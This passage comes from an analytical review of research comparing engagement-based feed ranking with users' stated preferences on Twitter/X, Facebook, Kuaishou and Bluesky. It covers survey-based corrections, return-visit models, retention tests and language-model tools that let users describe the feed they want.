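| All, reverse-chronological | 62.6% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| All, ranked | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Political, reverse-chronological | 59.8% | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Political, ranked | 55.7% | 22.4% | 22.0% |

Overall, users valued the ranked tweets slightly more than tweets sorted by time (0.06 SD), but they valued the ranked political tweets less (−0.18 SD). The ranked feed had roughly one extra unwanted tweet for every 17 political tweets, though users still wanted more than half of the political tweets that the algorithm picked. The overall result is arguably more damaging for engagement ranking, because Twitter's algorithm drew on a huge record of behaviour and kept people on the site for longer, yet users rated its choices barely higher than tweets sorted by time.

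Learning from engagement was only one of the differences between the feeds that the study compared. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, in about 8% of all the ranked tweets, and 151 times in the reverse-chronological ones. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The ranked feed also contained more tweets by people the user did not follow, and users might not want political opinions from strangers even if they accept them from friends. Either a boost to Musk's tweets or the additional tweets from strangers could explain some of the unwanted political tweets, even if the algorithm did not treat hasty behaviour as a sign of what users wanted.

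### Sorting the same tweets by what users wanted

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. For each user, they took the tweets from both feeds, gave each a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to the other side. This penalty only broke ties, because a hostile tweet the user wanted still ranked above a friendly one the user was indifferent to.

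The table compares these feeds with the originals. The random-mix column gives a rough estimate of how ten tweets drawn at random from the same pool would score, based on the midpoint of the two original feeds' scores.

| Average per tweet | Reverse-chronological | Ranked | Random mix | Stated preference | With hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
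| Hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 10.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Happiness felt by reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Effect on view of out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Wanted (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The stated-preference feed showed less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and it made readers happier. But the random mix would have produced about two-thirds of the fall in anger and hostility, because half the pool came from the calmer reverse-chronological feed. Asking users accounts for the remaining third and for all of the extra happiness, but for none of the small improvement in how readers felt about their opponents. The stated-preference feed still showed more anger than the reverse-chronological one.

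The simulation could not have changed much because it had few tweets to choose from. The pool held about twenty tweets per user, or closer to eighteen without duplicates, and the average user wanted about eleven of them. Choosing ten of those eleven mostly meant leaving out tweets that the user had turned down or didn't care about. Users could give only three possible answers, so the method also couldn't distinguish tweets they loved from tweets they would merely accept. A real platform could choose from thousands of posts, and the effects might be larger or quite different.

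Because of all those ties, the hostility penalty could reduce attacks without giving users fewer tweets they wanted. In the ranked feed, 34% of political tweets attacked the reader's out-group. Sorting by stated preference left this share almost unchanged at 33%, because readers were fairly tolerant of attacks on their opponents, but the penalty halved it to 17%.

### Comparing X's feed with people's values

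Epstein and colleagues asked about something broader than individual posts. Their survey of X users, from September and October 2024, used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Its 19 values fall into four clusters:

- conservation, which includes tradition, security and following rules
- openness to change, which includes independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement
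- self-transcendence, which includes caring for others and protecting nature

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that each user followed, so strangers' posts can't explain the results. They estimated how the values in a post affected its chance of promotion to the "For You" feed. Conservation had the largest positive estimate (0.133), followed by openness to change (0.034). The estimates for self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054) were negative, meaning that X was less likely to promote posts expressing those values.

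To compare this pattern with a person's own values, they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists. With just the four clusters, X's order is conservation, openness, self-enhancement, self-transcendence. Take a made-up user who puts self-transcendence first, then openness, conservation and self-enhancement. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Another user who puts conservation first, then self-transcendence, openness and self-enhancement would get +0.4.

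The study did this for all 19 values and averaged the results. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X promoted had a slightly negative match (−0.15).

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted, main study | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promoted, replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
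| Values users thought X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The mismatch for Democrats held up in the preregistered replication. For Republicans, it was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them, so the paper's claim that X promotes values at odds with those of both parties is well supported only for Democrats. Users from both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

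The paper seems to compare every user with the same estimates of which values X promotes. If so, the result shows that X favoured, across the whole platform, some values that many users do not put first, but not that the algorithm's inferences about each user were wrong.

Epstein and colleagues have little evidence for their explanation, the loop of angry replies. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. If replies were 6.8% of these, there were only about 65, split between the parties. That is too few to say confidently that Democrats' replies clash with their values while Republicans' do not. The researchers write that future work must test the mechanism "causally and at high power".

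Stanford HAI wrote in its summary of the study that the algorithm moves further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour. The study can't show this because it did not compare more and less accurate versions of the algorithm.

The study also did not ask users whether they wanted particular posts. A nurse who puts caring first may still want to follow a bitter row about hospital funding, and an AI model might label most of those posts as expressing other values. Milli and colleagues' question provides information closer to what a ranking system needs. Their users also judged the ranked feed less harshly, and slightly preferred it overall. However, the two studies are 19 months apart, and the algorithm could have changed in that time.

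### Young adults build a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), listed the values that should guide that person's feed, and built an ideal feed from 15 real Facebook posts.

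The researchers compared each participant's feed with one that ordered the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement order less than random feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. Someone who ignored popularity would have matched the random feeds on average, so participants must have tended to move popular posts down or leave them out. Their feeds also put more reliable sources near the top.

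The result is striking but narrow, because all 20 feeds came from the same 15 posts, which the researchers had chosen to contrast fact-checkers with conspiracy pages and reliable outlets with partisan ones. Different posts might have produced a different result. The engagement order also reflected popularity among all users, whereas a real feed would have used the fictional user's own history.

The bigger problem is that participants chose posts for a fictional user rather than for themselves. The researchers did this so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. But people may be more high-minded about what a stranger should read than about what they would enjoy themselves. One participant left out a post because the fictional user didn't "need to deal with something like this", which sounds like a judgment about what was good for the user rather than what the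 user would enjoy. Two others instead chose posts as a company might to keep people on its site.

The study tested participants' own preferences in an earlier survey. They had one minute to react to eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight others according to how much they would like similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. The study is weak evidence of how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since it required only that someone react to a low-quality post but give that kind of post at most one coin. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so one coin is close to average and hardly a sign that someone wants to avoid such posts.

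### Do stated preferences favour one's own group?

In Agan and colleagues' Facebook audits, a feed ranked by users' ratings would have shown people slightly less content from their own racial or religious group than News Feed did. By contrast, of the three Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues compared, the one based on users' stated preferences had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other side.

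Engagement ranking also had different effects on the two platforms. In an earlier version of the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues reported that the reader's own side produced 48% of political tweets in the reverse-chronological feed and 50% in the ranked one, while the other side's share rose from 11% to 16%. Twitter's algorithm was adding tweets from the other side, and ranking by users' ratings removed them.

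Milli and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be more deliberate than racial or religious ones. This is plausible, since someone who would be ashamed to skip a friend's post because of the friend's race may be willing to say they don't want to hear from the other party. But shame affects what people tell researchers as well as what they want. If the Facebook users were hiding a preference for their own group, the two studies' results may differ partly because those users felt less free to be honest.

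A simpler explanation is that the studies classified posts differently. The Facebook study grouped posts by who had posted them, so a holiday photo by someone of another race counted as an out-group post. The Twitter study grouped tweets by what they said, so an opponent's holiday photo would count as non-political and belong to neither side. The Twitter users were turning down opinions they disagreed with, which people can do without disliking the people who hold them. This difference alone could produce the conflicting results, even if people thought about race and politics in the same way.

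The choice of tweets probably contributed too. About half the pool came from the engagement-ranked feed, which favoured hostile tweets, so many of the opponents' tweets may have been insulting. Sorting by stated preference reduced attacks on the reader's own side but hardly changed attacks on the other side. Some users may have objected more to the insults than to the politics. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people might welcome civil posts from opponents if more were available.

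Tweets from the other side doubled from 8% to 16% of political tweets for left-leaning users, but stayed at 21% for right-leaning ones. This fits badly with one way of reconciling the studies, which is that haste makes people overlook posts by other racial groups but argue with political opponents. Engagement would then differ from stated preference in opposite directions, and an explanation that fits either result is hard to disprove. If arguing were the cause, both groups should have seen more of their opponents, unless people on the left argue much more. A general boost for right-leaning accounts would also fit these figures.

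Kim and colleagues found that their participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, and they take this as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But the 15 posts were politically mixed by design. The participants were also choosing for someone else, and people may recommend balance to others more readily than they choose it for themselves. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't keep seeing the same kind of content.

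A better test would have the same users rate the same posts, and would record each poster's race and party and whether the post was political. Until someone runs that test, there isn't enough evidence to say whether asking users generally reduces or increases own-group bias.

### Ratings and ordinary scrolling

Survey ratings are most useful for comparing feeds. If participants were tired, or too polite to say no, this probably affected their ratings of both feeds, so the difference between the feeds is more reliable than either score alone. Participants did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 16% of those in the other feed, and this comparison is more informative than the 22% alone.

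The comparison may be slightly unfair to the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted a tweet only after asking how much anger it expressed and, for political tweets, whether it was hostile. Those earlier questions may have made people more critical of hostile tweets, which were more common in the ranked feed. Asking some participants first whether they wanted the tweet would show whether this happened.

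A survey also makes participants read and answer several questions about unwanted tweets that they would normally scroll past in a fraction of a second. And ratings of single posts don't add up to a rating of a feed. Someone might want each of ten political tweets when asked about them one at a time, but not want to see all ten in a row.

Users' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports that people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, than recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service. Users could therefore rank the same posts differently depending on whether they are asked "Do you want to see this?", "Did you enjoy it?" or "Was it worth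 your time?" Milli and colleagues asked a version of the first question, which may not best capture reflective preference.

None of these studies recorded how people responded to posts in their own feeds and then asked them whether they had wanted to see those posts. The extension in the Twitter study hid the tweets while collecting them, so there was no behaviour to compare with the ratings. The study shows that Twitter's ranking departed from what users said they wanted, but only suggests that their hasty replies and clicks were the reason. To find out, researchers would need to log people's ordinary scrolling and later ask them about a sample of the same posts.

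## Correcting behavioural data with surveys and statistical models

Platforms already log how people scroll, and they can put a question under any post. They could compare what users do with what they say about the same posts, and so reinterpret the log instead of discarding it. Researchers have proposed several ways to reinterpret the log, each of which adds something it lacks, such as survey answers or an assumption about which actions people think about before taking.

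### Learning where ratings and behaviour differ

Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs ratings for only a small sample of posts. For each sampled post, the platform has a rating *u* and a record of behaviour *c*, which it must put on a common scale. It trains a model to predict the gap between them from features of the post and the user. It then adds the predicted gap to the engagement score of every post, including those nobody rated:

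corrected score = predicted *c* + predicted (*u* − *c*)

On a hypothetical scale where 0 is average, political posts average 0.6 for clicks and −0.1 for ratings. Subtracting the click average from the rating average gives a correction of −0.7. Gardening posts average 0 for clicks and 0.3 for ratings, so their correction is +0.3. A political post with an engagement score of 1.0 falls to 0.3, and a gardening post with a score of 0.2 rises to 0.5 and overtakes it.

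A milder political post with a score of 0.4 falls to −0.3, so it stays below the other political post. If the gap model uses only a post's topic, ratings determine how topics rank against each other, but the order within each topic still depends on clicks. A post that got more clicks because it was insulting still ranks above politer posts on the same topic. A more detailed gap model could fix this but would need more ratings.

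The Facebook audit gives an idea of how large a sample is needed. With 28,747 posts, the researchers measured an own-group advantage of 1.19 slots, with a standard error of 0.21. If they had split those posts evenly into 100 kinds and measured each separately, the standard errors would have been about 2.1 slots, larger than the advantage itself. Statistical models can share information between similar kinds of post, but a small sample will still allow only a coarse correction.

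The method doesn't require the platform to decide in advance which groups might suffer from bias. If users click on a group's posts less often than their ratings of those posts would suggest, the gap model can detect this from any features that reveal the group. The method depends mainly on the assumption that ratings measure what users want. If users rate posts to look good, the correction brings that distortion into the ranking. Agan and colleagues have not tested the method.

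### Extrapolating from automatic to deliberate actions

Agan and colleagues also propose a method that can work without ratings, which is to compare quick actions with slow ones. If quick actions are more biased, the difference between the two may show the direction of the bias. In their survey, 576 adults reported how carefully they considered different actions on social media, streaming services and shopping sites, and how long they thought before taking them. The answers differed considerably between actions, even on the same kind of site.

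The calculation is simplest on the logit scale, which replaces a probability *P* with ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). In the choice model behind the film experiments, the logit for an out-group post is its value to the user minus a share lost to bias. Say the value is 1, and the bias is 0.4 for letting a video play and 0.1 for commenting. The platform then observes 0.6 for playing and 0.9 for commenting. It cannot see the 0.1 still missing from the comments, but it can see the difference of 0.3 between the two actions. If it knows that one bias is four times the other, it can work out that the missing part is a third of that difference:

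0.9 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 1

More generally, if the bias in the automatic action is *r* times the bias in the deliberate one, the platform adds 1/(*r* − 1) of the difference to the deliberate measure. It would train a model to predict the difference from a post's features so that it could also correct new posts. Survey correction is the special case in which the deliberate measure is an unbiased rating, so the platform adds nothing to it.

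The result depends heavily on *r*. The table uses the same two observations throughout.

| Assumed ratio of the biases | Estimated value | Equivalent chance of choosing the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 77% |
| 4 (correct) | 1.00 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 72% |

An own-group post that the user values just as much scores 1 whatever the ratio, so a platform that assumed a ratio of 2 would rank the out-group post above it.

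Surveys of automaticity can only rank behaviours by how automatic they are. They can show that people think harder about commenting than about letting a video play, but someone who thinks twice as long is not necessarily half as biased. From the ranking alone, the platform can infer that the true value is above 0.9, but not how far above. The film experiments don't establish the ratio between the biases either, because the own-group advantage grew under time pressure in one sample but not in the other.

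The method also assumes that bias is the only reason the gap between two actions varies from post to post. The extra effort of commenting rather than watching does no harm if it is the same for every post, because it shifts all the scores equally. But people may watch recipe videos to the end without commenting, and comment on arguments they barely watched. The method would then treat the recipes as overrated and push the arguments up. On X, Democrats' likes matched their values fairly well while their replies clashed with them slightly, even though a reply takes more work than a like. Extrapolating from likes to replies would probably have made their feeds worse.

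### Calibrating every action against one rare signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Users could press "See less often" on these notifications, though few did. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value, so they used it as an "anchor" to estimate how likely it is that a user valued a notification, given everything else the user did with it.

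Their data covered three days of notifications to millions of Twitter users. They drew a diagram of which actions depend on which. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet. To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, the researchers used a set that Twitter had sent at random.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the anchor works. Twitter's algorithm sends 100,000 notifications, and the researchers assume that users value half of them. They also assume that users value none of the notifications chosen at random. Users open 4% of the random notifications, so they probably open about 2,000 of the algorithm's 50,000 unwanted ones. Suppose they press "See less often" on 40 of those, or 2%, but on only 0.2% of the notifications they open and reply to. The second rate is a tenth of the first, so about a tenth of the tweets with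 replies are unwanted and users value the other 90%.

The assumption that half of the notifications were valuable affects the estimates but not their order. If the assumed share were 80%, the estimate for replies would rise from 90% to 96%, and the estimates for other actions after opening would rise too.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes replying to an unwanted tweet doesn't affect whether someone presses the button. Someone infuriated by a tweet may argue with it instead of pressing the button. If replying halves their chance of pressing it, 20% of the tweets with replies were unwanted, not 10%. The method would then count some angry replies as signs that users valued the tweet, which is the error it is meant to correct.

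On the real data, Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated that users valued 69% of the notifications they opened from their phone's home screen, 93% of those they replied to and 95% of those they lingered on for more than 12 seconds. The model also accounted for combinations of actions. Spending a long time in the app was a good sign if the user had come in through the notification (91%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (64%). A weighted sum like X's can't make that distinction, because it gives each action the same weight whatever else the user did.

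With an earlier version of the diagram, the researchers estimated that users valued only 25% of the notifications they lingered on for more than 12 seconds. They then noticed that people tend to open a tweet before deciding to press "See less often", and adding this link raised the estimate to 95%. The change was sensible, but the data and the button stayed the same, so the estimate depends on getting the diagram right. The researchers checked the final model by judging whether its results looked reasonable, and did not compare them with survey answers.

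Some outside evidence suggests that rare negative signals are useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook found people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company used actions such as closing a post to predict dislikes, and ranked posts partly by those predictions, its score on a survey asking whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%.

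### Inferring value from return visits

Another approach is to look at when people come back instead of what they do during a visit. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a moreish visit brings people back soon or not at all, while a worthwhile one has a longer effect. Their model lets the rate of visits rise and fall, whereas in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues a user either opens the app or gives it up.

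They describe that rate with a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. At time *t*, the expected rate of visits is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *s*)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *s*))]

where the sum covers every earlier visit, and *s* is the time of that visit. The base rate μ covers visits that earlier ones did not prompt. The average number of extra visits that a visit prompts directly is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through value. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster.

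Suppose β₁ is 4 per day and β₂ is 1 per day, so that half of the impulse effect is gone after about 4 hours and half of the value effect after about 17 hours. The table compares a moreish visit (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with a worthwhile one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4). Each prompts half an extra visit on average, so we have to distinguish them by the timing of the returns rather than the number.

| Addition to the rate of visits per day | Moreish visit | Worthwhile visit |
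|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The platform starts with a list of numbers describing each item, the times of a user's visits and what the user saw on each visit. It then finds the parameters that make the observed visits most likely. These include two lists of the user's tastes, one for impulse and one for value. The platform ranks items by how well they match the value list.

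Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of parameters fits a given pattern of returns, and that the estimates approach it as data accumulate. The two effects must fade at different rates, and the visits must include enough variety to separate the user's tastes. For some period, the user must be in a position where they would see the same items whenever they arrived. What the platform shows also can't depend on when the user visited before. A real feed is unlikely to meet this last condition, because it changes in response to earlier visits.

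The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one. The researchers interpret the slow effect as value, but habit can also have a slow effect. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, use stayed lower for weeks after the payments stopped. If some posts build a habit that lasts as long, this method would count them as especially valuable. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and they accept that users may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. The method could also undervalue a useful video, since someone who found the repair video they needed may have no reason to come back.

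They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model, so the results show how well it works when people behave as the model assumes. It recovered the true parameters well when the fast effect faded four times as quickly as the slow one, but made very large errors in estimating users' tastes when the rates were equal. Ranking by estimated value gave simulated users the most benefit possible, while ranking by a mixture of impulse and value gave them roughly half as much when the two conflicted even slightly.

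One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all for one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. A platform would have to pool data from many similar users, as the researchers suggest, or accept much rougher estimates.

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, has tried a simpler version. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking model trained to predict whether people will return to saved Pins. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. Returning to something saved a week ago is probably more deliberate than clicking on something new. But the test mainly shows that Pinterest can increase the behaviour it trained the model to predict, and people may save and revisit things they would be better off without.

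### What platforms ask and how they use the answers

Platforms have used signals other than engagement for years. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven large platforms, most of which gave substantial weight to quality scores. These scores rate a post as, say, clickbait or spam, and are the same for every viewer. When Facebook removed some of them from the feeds of a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, a test lasting a week or two would have favoured the clickbait.

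Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. Because few people answer, a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are weak for judging a single post but may still help a system choose among thousands.

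Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants said people often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. In 2018 YouTube used a scale with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can also try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change, so that the answers partly reflect what the company wanted to do.

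Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that comes close to survey correction. Facebook asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict their answers from inputs that include the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watching and other behaviour. Facebook then moves videos up or down the ranking according to predicted interest.

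When Facebook's older rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, which still left it wrong more than a third of the time. In a live test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Users evidently liked the selection better, at least by the measure Facebook had trained the model on. But the survey question doesn't directly measure what users would prefer on reflection, because a video can match someone's interests and still be one they wish they had skipped.

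### Few answers, and perhaps the wrong people

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those produce a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers mixed the answers in with the other training data, the far more numerous likes and watch times would outweigh them.

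Li and colleagues therefore added a separate branch to the ranking model. The branch learns only from questionnaire answers. It uses the main model's internal description of each video but can't change that description. The main model can use what the branch has learned, and a further training step pushes the main model to score videos that viewers called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. After training, only the main model ranks videos.

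As evidence that the survey answers were valid, Li and colleagues reported that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the videos in question, and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that people were not just clicking answers carelessly. However, surveys are mainly useful for finding cases where behaviour and preference disagree, and general agreement between the two is little evidence that the answers are accurate in those cases.

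People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 60% of viewers are satisfied, and that satisfied viewers answer 2% of the time but dissatisfied ones only 1%. Then 75% of the answers will be positive. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, based on their age, region, activity and time on the platform. This is propensity weighting again, and it corrects only for differences that the platform has recorded. If two people have the same recorded traits and only the more satisfied one answers, weighting cannot recover the other's opinion.

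The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point of the video, so it gets no answers from people who leave sooner. Meta's survey could appear after any video, including skipped ones. Its responses therefore represent the whole feed better, though people may not have seen enough of a skipped video to judge it.

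### Effects on retention

Companies care a lot about retention (whether people keep coming back). In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues reported that several platforms had found a link between predicted survey answers and long-term retention, but said they knew of no clear public evidence for it. Companies have since published results from live tests. Where the table gives two figures, researchers ran the test in two parts of the app or on two versions of the ranking system.

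| Change to the ranking | Length of test | Change in retention measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire (Li and colleagues) | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% |
| Stated intention to return (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Interest survey on Facebook Reels (Meta) | Not given | Increase, no figure given |

These effects are tiny. Bakhshi and colleagues measured sessions per user, so for someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.030% increase is about one extra visit a year. Small gains are normal in systems that engineers have tuned for years. *DrEM* (2026) made a short-video ranking less sensitive to prediction errors, which are largest for rare actions, and the seven-day measure that Li and colleagues used rose by 0.017% and 0.020%. That is nearly half the gain from the questionnaire, without asking users anything new. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026),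 which corrects for bias in satisfaction data, also reports a gain in retention. None of the tests with a published length ran for more than two weeks, so they can't rule out a later reversal like the ones at Facebook and YouTube.

Bakhshi and colleagues also compared three survey questions, each with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. Their initial model used people's behaviour and other data to predict whether they would return the next day, and was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised this to 83%. Adding their answers to "Was this video worth your time?" or to the question about interests made no significant difference.

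The "worth your time" question is probably the closest of the three to reflective preference. Its failure may partly reflect people's tendency to give everything a high score, and one video may not affect the next day's visit much. But if the result holds over longer periods, it weakens the case for methods that infer value from return visits. It also gives companies a commercial reason to ask people whether they will return, and someone with an unwanted habit could honestly answer "very likely".

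## Asking users what they want and letting them steer

A survey uses a few people's answers to adjust everybody's feed, whereas an instruction such as "fewer arguments, more gardening" applies only to the feed of the user who gives it. Users can ask for things they have never clicked on, which a record of their behaviour would miss. But they have to know what to ask for, put it into words and keep the instruction up to date.

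Platforms have long let users mark posts as "not interested" and mute topics. They can also let users write requests in ordinary words, because large language models can check whether a post fits a request.

### From a sentence to a ranking

In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Princeton University for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model suggests sources, such as accounts and search terms, and content to include or limit. The user can edit all of these suggestions. Bonsai then gathers recent posts from the sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10. Posts that match a strong preference get 8 or more, posts the user wants less often get 1 or 2, and Bonsai removes posts that get 0.

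It then ranks the remaining posts by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity, and the user picks the proportions from four presets. Popularity is the number of likes plus three times the reposts and twice the replies, so engagement still affects the ranking. But Bonsai doesn't try to predict what each user will react to.

On a platform with billions of posts, asking a large language model about each one would be far too slow. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a faster substitute for the language model and used it to recommend films. They had language models write requests and score how well films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two networks to approximate those scores, similar to the pair X uses to search for candidate posts. The system can process the films in advance, so a new request needs only one quick calculation. The request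 can change which films the system finds as well as their order.

The request then becomes one more term in the ranking formula:

new score = engagement score + *w* × match

Here "match" estimates how well an item satisfies the request, and *w* is a weight that the company sets, or could let the user set. Suppose the bus complaint and the garden photo keep their August scores on X, and a model rates their match with "fewer arguments, more gardening" at 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

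| Weight on the request | Complaint | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.238 |

The garden photo comes first only if the weight is above about 0.03. With a lower weight, a company could accept the request, interpret it perfectly and still show the complaint first.

Carroll and colleagues tested their system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, they rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 4.9 without requests and 5.7 with them, and the ease of expressing what they wanted at 3.2 and 6.2. The share of recommended films they had already seen was 15% without requests and 5% with them.

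Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that requests do not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate drop in engagement. They set the weight on the request at 0.995. If that is a share out of 1, as their description of the method suggests, past ratings hardly affected the recommendations, and we can learn little from the test about how to balance ratings and requests.

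### What people leave out

People often give too little detail when they describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. One of their participants asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed mostly about soccer. When asked which sports they meant, the participant named the main American football, basketball and baseball leagues and the UFC (mixed martial arts).

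A language model interviews the user, asking first what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what qualities the posts should have, such as a neutral tone. After each answer, the user rates how important that preference is. The model then writes a detailed description of the feed, which a language model uses first to filter out irrelevant posts and then to rate the rest. When the researchers combined filtering and rating into one step, posts on topics the user had ruled out could still score highly because they had other qualities the user wanted.

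The researchers tested the interviews with 400 Americans who regularly used X. Everyone first described a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to an interview or to writing a second description with a short list of things to consider. The system built a feed from each description using the same set of Bluesky posts, and participants compared the top 20 posts in each feed.

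| How participants made the second description | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview made more people prefer the second feed and left fewer indifferent, but it didn't reduce the share who thought the second feed was worse.

Ratings of individual posts matched the overall preference. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%. In the feed based on their own first description, they liked 50% and disliked 28%. For a feed of 20 posts, the interview version had about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

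People who had been interviewed also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them more exacting. If so, it partly changed what they wanted as well as helping them express it.

The study had no engagement-ranked feed for comparison, so it can't show that people would prefer an interview feed to the one they already have. Participants also judged each feed only once, soon after describing it.

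More detail did not always help. Some participants found the interview feed too repetitive. Others had asked for more than the available posts could supply. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the first description than from the second, probably because the extra requirements in the second diluted the request that mattered most.

### The work of looking after a feed

El Malki and colleagues ran a longer study in the summer of 2025, interviewing 15 Bluesky users before and after they tried Bonsai for 6 to 25 days. The users built 36 feeds in total. Four people put considerable effort into improving their feeds and thought it was worth it. Five were satisfied with their first attempt and hardly changed it. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another.

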